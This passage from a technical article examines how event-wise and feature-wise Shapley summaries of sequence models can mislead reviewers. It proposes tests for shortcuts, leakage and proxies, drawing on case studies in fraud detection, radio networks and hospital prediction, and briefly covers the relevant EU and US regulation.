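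The two methods are nearly equal on three of the datasets, and without error bars those differences are too small to interpret. The differences between datasets are much larger. The 0.378 on the brain recordings does not necessarily mean that TimeSHAP's estimates were inaccurate, because even exact Shapley values can have low faithfulness when inputs interact.

Suppose a model adds 0.50 if an account has a new device, a new location or both, and 0.10 if the transfer is at night. For an account with all three, the exact Shapley values are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.10.

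| Inputs set to the baseline | Sum of attributions | Fall in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Device | 0.25 | 0 |
| Location | 0.25 | 0 |
| Night | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Device and location | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Device and night | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Location and night | 0.35 | 0.10 |

The same explanation has a correlation of -1, the worst possible, with sets of one input and 1, the best possible, with sets of two. A faithfulness score therefore means little without the size of the sets, which Cheng and colleagues do not report.

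The score also covers the explanation of one input at a time, so a high average score does not show that a summary of many explanations is accurate. Suppose the correct attributions for device and age are 0.4 and 0.1 in one account, and 0.1 and 0.3 in another. Device has the higher mean, 0.25 against 0.20. If a faulty method tripled the second account's attributions, age would have the higher mean, 0.50 against 0.35. Both explanations would keep the same faithfulness scores, because multiplying all of an account's attributions by three does not change the correlation. Checking each account's total, as described earlier, would reveal the error.

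Bhatt and colleagues present faithfulness as a measure for single inputs and leave finding a model's overall feature importances to future work. An analyst could test a summary by ranking features on one set of accounts and measuring their effects on another, as in the deletion test above.

### Would a reviewer notice a shortcut?

These tests all compare numbers, but a summary is only useful if a person can draw the right conclusion from it. A demanding test would be to plant a shortcut (a pattern that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task) and see whether reviewers find it without being told to look for it.

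For a fraud model, the shortcut could be a login from one of the bank's own offices. The analyst adds one such login at a random position from t = -6 to t = -1 in 60% of the fraudulent training histories and 1% of the legitimate ones, then trains the model. Before drawing any plots, the analyst should remove the planted logins from some test accounts and check that the scores fall. Models do not always use every informative input, and if this one does not use the office logins, plots that leave them out would be correct.

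Suppose that 30% of the plotted alarms contain a planted login, each with an attribution of 0.30. If these logins are spread evenly over six positions, they add only 0.015 to each mean in the event plot. In the feature plot, they could add as much as 0.09 to the features for the IP address and location. A reader might well notice the higher bars, but fraud analysts expect location to matter, so the reader could easily take this evidence of the shortcut as a sign that the model is sensible.

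A study of readers therefore needs a comparison with a clean model. If 12 of 20 reviewers question the location features after seeing plots of the model with the shortcut, but 10 of 20 also question them after seeing plots of a clean model, the plots have helped very little. The first question should be open, such as what the reviewer would want to investigate before release. Asking whether the model relies too much on location would give the answer away and only test whether reviewers can confirm a suspicion they already have.

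Another group of reviewers could receive the plots together with ten complete account histories, where the office logins would be visible. Comparing the groups would show whether reading individual cases helps. Participants in Eini Porat and colleagues' study had a different task, which was to recognise a stock-price model's predictions. Someone could learn to predict that an account with an office login will get a high score without asking whether it should.

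## How do practitioners use the summaries to review a model?

Reviewers are less likely to overlook a shortcut if they write down what the plots should look like before drawing them, then check the plots for differences.

1. Confirm that the model predicts well enough to be worth explaining.
2. Write down which features it should rely on and how far back it should look.
3. Fix the sequences, baseline, explanation software and pruning tolerance.
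4. Draw both plots for all the sequences together, and again for each group of interest.
5. List every departure from the written expectation.
6. Test each departure in a way that does not depend on the explanation.

### Before drawing the plots

The first step, which is easy to skip, is to check how well the model predicts. *Neural network analysis of the contribution of psychotropic prescription sequences* describes a recurrent model that predicts adverse events in psychiatric patients from the drugs they have received. Attributions averaged by time point were highest in the few months before several of the events, including seizures and pneumonia. But the model's mean AUC was only 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, so these averages may describe the model correctly and still be poor evidence about when the drugs do harm.

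Analysts should write down their expectations before they see any plots, and each expectation has to be specific enough that a plot could contradict it. "Recent behaviour should matter" fits almost any event plot. For a fraud model, the analysts could write that a new device should be among the five features with the highest attribution, that the last ten events should have at least 80% of the attribution, and that the client's home branch should have an attribution below 0.01.

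*Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) shows why it is useful to state a hypothesis, in this case that an LSTM and a tree-based model detect fraud in complementary ways. The correlation between their feature rankings was -0.145 (95% interval -0.411 to 0.126), and the paper reports that the rankings do not confirm the hypothesis. Without a stated hypothesis, a reader could easily have taken the weak correlation as a sign that the two models complement each other.

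In the same paper, two SHAP explainers applied to the same LSTM produced feature rankings with a correlation of only 0.49 on 200 observations, which is a reason to choose the explanation software in advance. Someone who tries several explainers and keeps the most sensible-looking plot has a good chance of finding one that matches what they expected. The reviewer, not the model's owner, should choose the sequences and the baseline, because that choice can hide an input's importance.

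### Four departures in a fraud model

The table lists four departures that could come up in reviews of a fraud model. The last two would not normally occur together. Leakage means that the training data contain information about the outcome that will be unavailable, or will mean something different, when the model is in use. A proxy is a feature that stands in for another.

| Departure | Innocent explanation | Possible fault | Deciding test |
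|---|---|---|---|
| The home branch ranks third among the features | Thieves targeted one branch's clients | The branch is a proxy for ethnicity | Compare error rates by group, then retrain without the branch |
| A new device has almost no attribution | Location carries the same information | The device data feed has stopped | Inspect the raw values by month, then shuffle device and location |
| A fifth of the attribution is on events before t = -100 | Thieves prefer long-established accounts | Leakage through the length of the history | Cut all histories to the same length and retrain |
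| Nearly all the attribution is on t = 0 | The latest event includes totals for the past week | The model does not use the history | Swap the earlier events between accounts |

One of the features with a negative mean in the Feedzai plot was a physical branch. Bento and colleagues group it with features that represent the client's authentication and security, but that description fits a security token better than a branch. The branch people use often indicates where they live, and through that their income or ethnicity.

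Suppose the fraud model wrongly flags 0.9% of legitimate cases overall but 2.4% of those from a minority group, and the bank retrains it without the branch. If the group's rate falls to 1.0% and recall stays near 80%, the branch caused most of the disparity and contributed little to recall. If the rate stays at 2.3%, the model is probably using other features in its place. If the rate falls but recall drops to 70%, the bank has to weigh missed fraud against unequal treatment, which is a policy decision.

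For the missing device effect, reviewers check the raw data first because this is easy to do. If the "new device" field was 1 for about 4% of events every month until March and has been 0 ever since, the feed has almost certainly broken. Reviewers should also find out what the values stand for. In one Feedzai account, an IP feature had a high attribution, but its value was common throughout the data and so didn't look strange. Bento and colleagues then found that the address belonged to a cloud hosting provider, which their experts considered suspicious.

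If the device data are sound, the next test is to shuffle the device histories between accounts and count how many alarms change. Shuffling device and location together allows for the possibility that the model can use one in place of the other. Shuffling shows what the present model uses, which is what a bank needs to know if it is worried about the device feed failing tomorrow. A bank that wants to stop paying for the device data needs to retrain without them to see whether a new model would work well enough.

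Weight on very old events could come from how the bank assembled its training data. For example, analysts might have pulled the complete history of every fraud case but only the last 100 events of each legitimate account. Any event before t = -100 would then be a sure sign of fraud in the training data. In live use, every account would have its complete history, so the model could flag thousands of long-standing clients.

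Cutting every history to 100 events and retraining removes this clue, but it may also remove useful information, so a fall in recall has two possible causes. To tell them apart, the analyst tries to predict fraud from the number of events alone. If that works well on the training data, and investigators know of no reason why fraud should be related to the length of the history, the link probably comes from how the data were collected.

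When nearly all the weight is on the latest event (t = 0), the analyst can keep that event for each account and replace the earlier ones with another account's history. If the scores hardly change, the model does not use the history, perhaps because a software error resets its hidden state after every event. The analyst can also compare the full model with a model given only the latest event. If the simpler model catches as much fraud, the bank gains nothing by maintaining a sequence model.

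Retraining can also show whether order and timing matter. *FraudTransformer* (Aminian, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes a Transformer for payment fraud with one component for the time of each event and another for its position. The model did better than versions without either component on tens of millions of transactions and other events. This comparison is direct evidence that both components help, and it requires no baseline or attributions.

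An event plot with no visible pattern can be misleading too. *Exploring the potential and limitations of deep learning and explainable AI* describes models trained on life histories in which the outcome followed a known rule. The outcome was positive if a "dynamic" event and a "loss" event both occurred and the first dynamic event came before the first loss. In most of the models, the feature summary correctly ranked these two variables highest. The time summary showed no visible trend, although the rule depended on order.

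One of the models, an LSTM with attention, also gave negative attributions to parental diabetes, which is not part of the rule. In a real review, nobody would know the rule, and an expert could probably think of a reason why parental diabetes should matter.

### An expected feature near zero in radio networks

The best documented case of a summary leading to a changed model comes from telecommunications. *An Explainable Failure Prediction Framework for Neural Networks in Radio Access Networks* (Papry, Spinnato and colleagues, 2026) examines models that predict whether a radio link will fail the next day. The data came from the Turkish operator Turkcell and covered a rural and an urban network. Earlier researchers had given their models weather data because bad weather can disrupt high-frequency links.

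Papry and colleagues computed an attribution for every cell, summed these over time for each feature, and averaged the totals over correctly predicted failures. In a Transformer-based model, two measures of the link itself, the number of seconds it had been unavailable (0.488) and a count of background bit errors (0.314), made up almost 86% of the importance. Weather and fixed site details were close to zero.

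Weather was expected to matter, but its average contribution was near zero. The plot alone could not show whether the model relied on it. The averages were taken over signed values, so weather effects in opposite directions could have cancelled. They also left out missed failures and false alarms, where weather might have mattered more. To find out, Papry and colleagues removed the weather and site inputs, along with the parts of the network that processed them, and trained the smaller model from scratch.

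They did the same with an older LSTM-based model, but kept some of its weather inputs because those inputs had noticeable attributions. The F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct.

| Model | Weather inputs | Parameters | F1, rural | F1, urban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, original | yes | 13,400 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Transformer, reduced | no | 5,800 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
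| LSTM, original | yes | 154,700 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| LSTM, reduced | some | 11,000 | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The reduced Transformer did at least as well without the weather inputs as the original did with them. The rural gain is about the size of the variation between test periods, but the urban gain is larger. For every 100 failures in the urban network, the original model caught about 88 and raised about 64 false alarms, while the reduced model caught about 97 and raised about 36.

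The improvement may be slightly overstated. Papry and colleagues computed the attributions on failures in the test sets, used them to choose the inputs of the reduced models, and evaluated those models on the same data splits. Choosing the inputs on separate data would have avoided this problem. The effect is probably small, because they removed whole groups of inputs instead of picking single features that happened to do well. The reduced Transformer also differs from the original in structure, so the gain does not show that the weather data were harmful in themselves.

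Weather may still affect radio links despite this result. Rain could cause bit errors today and a failure tomorrow, and a model given the bit errors may not need the rain data to predict the failure. The LSTM did use weather on the same data, which Papry and colleagues attribute to its difficulty with complex series of many variables. They could test this explanation by retraining the LSTM without weather.

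They also checked the features that the summary ranked highest. With only the top two features, the reduced Transformer reached 96% of its full F1 score in the rural network and 67% in the urban one. Without the feature that measures seconds of unavailability, its F1 score fell to zero. Papry and colleagues present this as confirmation, since engineers already associate that measure with failures. But a link that is down today may simply still be down tomorrow, so a reviewer could compare the model with the rule "predict a failure if the link was unavailable today" and count how many of the predicted failures were new.

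Papry and colleagues also tested history length. With four, five and six days of history, the original Transformer had rural F1 scores of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.87. The differences are within the variation between test periods, but nothing suggests that the longer histories helped. They used four days from then on, based on the scores and not on an event plot.

### Leakage in hospital models

Hospital records are especially prone to leakage because staff respond to what they already know about a patient. A dying patient's last hours contain falling vital signs and the withdrawal of treatment, and a model that uses these can predict death accurately but too late. An event summary would show this as heavy weight on the latest events, but it would show the same pattern for a good model of sudden deterioration.

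In *Dynamic Prediction of Day Mortality in Patients With Trauma*, Millarch, Kaafarani and colleagues (2026) dealt with this before training. Their Transformer predicts death within 30 days from the records of 9,496 trauma patients in the Copenhagen region. For patients who died, they removed the last 10% of each record lasting up to six hours, the last 5% of those lasting up to 72 hours and the last 2% of longer ones. The record of a patient who died after ten days therefore lost its last 4.8 hours.

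Doctors may decide to withdraw treatment well before that, so some leakage could remain. However, there is good evidence that the model does not depend on this leakage. Its AUROC was already 0.905 one hour after first contact, compared with 0.962 on complete records. To check the later predictions, an analyst could remove the last full day from longer records and see how far the AUROC falls.

Their summaries give mean absolute SHAP values at successive times after the injury. Age consistently ranked near the top, as expected. More surprisingly, the hospital that first admitted the patient ranked just behind the ambulance crew's assessments of consciousness and breathing among the fixed categories. This may simply be because crews take the worst cases to the region's main trauma centre, so the hospital reflects their judgement. But a model that relies on this could predict poorly when the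 triage rules change, and the newest fifth of the data already had fewer visits to the main trauma bay. Retraining without the hospital and testing on that newest fifth would show whether including it improves predictions.

The injury severity score taken from clinical notes also became more important, and by day 14 it ranked highest among the continuous measurements. This may be partly because each summary includes only patients still in hospital. An analyst could check this by repeating the early summaries with only the patients who were still there on day 14.

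*TILTomorrow today* (Bhattacharyay, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2025) applied TimeSHAP to a harder case. Its recurrent models predict, on a five-level scale, how intensively doctors will treat pressure inside the skull the next day. The data cover 844 patients with brain injuries in 51 intensive care units and include 2,008 variables. By convention, a patient has the highest score on every day after surgeons remove part of the skull as a last resort. A model could therefore look accurate by recognising that a patient had had this operation.

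To plan for this, they compared the models with a baseline that repeats the last available score, trained other versions without treatments or doctors' impressions, and considered only variables recorded at least a day before a change in treatment. The baseline comparison is a good test for any model whose attribution is nearly all on the latest event.

The models without treatment variables explained up to 81% as much variation as the full models, so most of what the full models could predict was available from the patients' condition and injuries. But earlier treatment significantly improved the prediction of later reductions in treatment. Attributions alone could not have given the 81% figure, because a feature's Shapley value does not show how well a model would perform if it were retrained without that feature.

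### Three pictures of the same infections

An older study, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (Escudero-Arnanz, Soguero-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024), stopped at explaining its model's predictions. It used the records of 3,502 intensive care patients at a hospital near Madrid. For each of up to 14 days, a recurrent model predicted whether a patient had acquired bacteria resistant to several drugs. The researchers adapted TimeSHAP to explain every day's prediction and to handle stays of different lengths. They plotted importance by feature and day for all patients, for those with resistant bacteria and for those without.

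They expected a patient's surroundings to matter, and included 20 variables about the other patients on the ward, such as how many were taking each type of antibiotic. They then compared three methods.

| Method | Main findings for patients with resistant bacteria |
|---|---|
| Mutual information, a statistic that does not use the model | Ward occupancy, other patients' treatment, catheters and other invasive care |
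| Attention weights inside the model | Earlier cultures of three bacteria, some antibiotics, other patients' penicillin |
| The adapted TimeSHAP | Earlier cultures of two bacteria, with a slight effect of sulfonamides |

All three methods agree poorly on the ward variables, which barely appear in the TimeSHAP results. Under the procedure above, these are features that were expected to matter but have attributions near zero, and the deciding test is to retrain the model without the 20 variables. Escudero-Arnanz and colleagues instead judged the methods by how well they matched clinical knowledge, and preferred attention for its detail. Comparing the methods with clinical knowledge can't reveal whether clinical expectations about the model are wrong.

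The antibiotic features are worth testing for leakage. The model also makes predictions for the days after a positive culture, when doctors may have changed the treatment because of the result. The polypeptide group, one of the antibiotic groups with high attention, includes colistin, which doctors often reserve for resistant infections. The model might therefore be recognising treatment for an infection that the hospital had already found. Scoring only the days before the first positive culture would show whether it is, and could also show whether the model's rising sensitivity over time is real.

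Escudero-Arnanz and colleagues report no changes to the model based on the explanations, but they do draw conclusions for the ward. They suggest, among other things, that patients with certain non-resistant bacteria on admission should go into preventive isolation, and that patients with other, less dangerous bacteria could stay with the rest. The second suggestion is risky because the best version of the model had a sensitivity of about 68%, so it missed roughly a third of the positive days, and because an attribution does not show that a germ is safe. The first would do less harm if wrong, but it also needs evidence from actual infections.

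### Why agreement with experts is weak evidence

A specialist clinician supported all the interpretations in the intensive care study, but such agreement is easy to obtain. The same applies to the fraud analysts' agreement with the Feedzai plots.

One reason is that engineers choose most features because they expect them to matter. Suppose a model has 43 features and analysts would accept 40 of them as plausible signs of fraud. If a plot ranked the features at random, the top three would all be plausible 80% of the time. If analysts would accept only 30, this would still happen a third of the time.

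Experts can also explain a feature after seeing it. Bento and colleagues list client age among the features that agree with domain knowledge, because older people are more susceptible to fraud. Their bias audit found a real problem despite this agreement.

User ratings have a similar weakness. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (2026), participants in an internal audit study each reviewed SHAP explanations for 20 flagged transactions and rated the explanations 4.3 out of 5 on average. They particularly liked that the attributions gave them wording for their audit findings. The feature summary ranked amount first, followed by transaction frequency, change of location and hour. It contained only these four features, all reasonable signs of fraud, so an auditor would have accepted almost any ranking.

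Auditors found the format useful, which matters if a bank wants them to read explanations, but their ratings are not evidence that the explanations were correct. A better test would give some participants the explanation of a different transaction with a similar amount. If those explanations also scored about 4.3, the ratings would have little to do with accuracy, and the wording in the audit findings could be wrong.

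### What official rules require

The EU's AI Act of 2024 lists systems that assess creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts those that detect financial fraud, so a model like Feedzai's would not count as high-risk. The Act also lists emergency patient triage as high-risk, and Millarch and colleagues name triage as one possible use of their model.

Article 13 of the Act calls for high-risk systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. It does not prescribe Shapley values or any other method. The two summaries could be part of the documentation if it also states the baseline, the sequences and the results of the tests. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. An average over a thousand other people does not explain the system's role in one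 person's decision, so the organisation would need at least a local explanation and an account of how staff used the score.

In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued SR 11-7, guidance on banks' models. It called for critical review by people who are independent of the model's development and competent to challenge it. It said validation should cover the soundness of the model's design, continued monitoring, and a comparison of the model's outputs with actual outcomes. Event-wise and feature-wise summaries can support the review of the design, and repeating them every month could help with monitoring. They cannot replace the comparison with outcomes, because attributions don't show whether the alarms were right. Supervisors revise such guidance, so a bank should check which version is in force when it plans a review.
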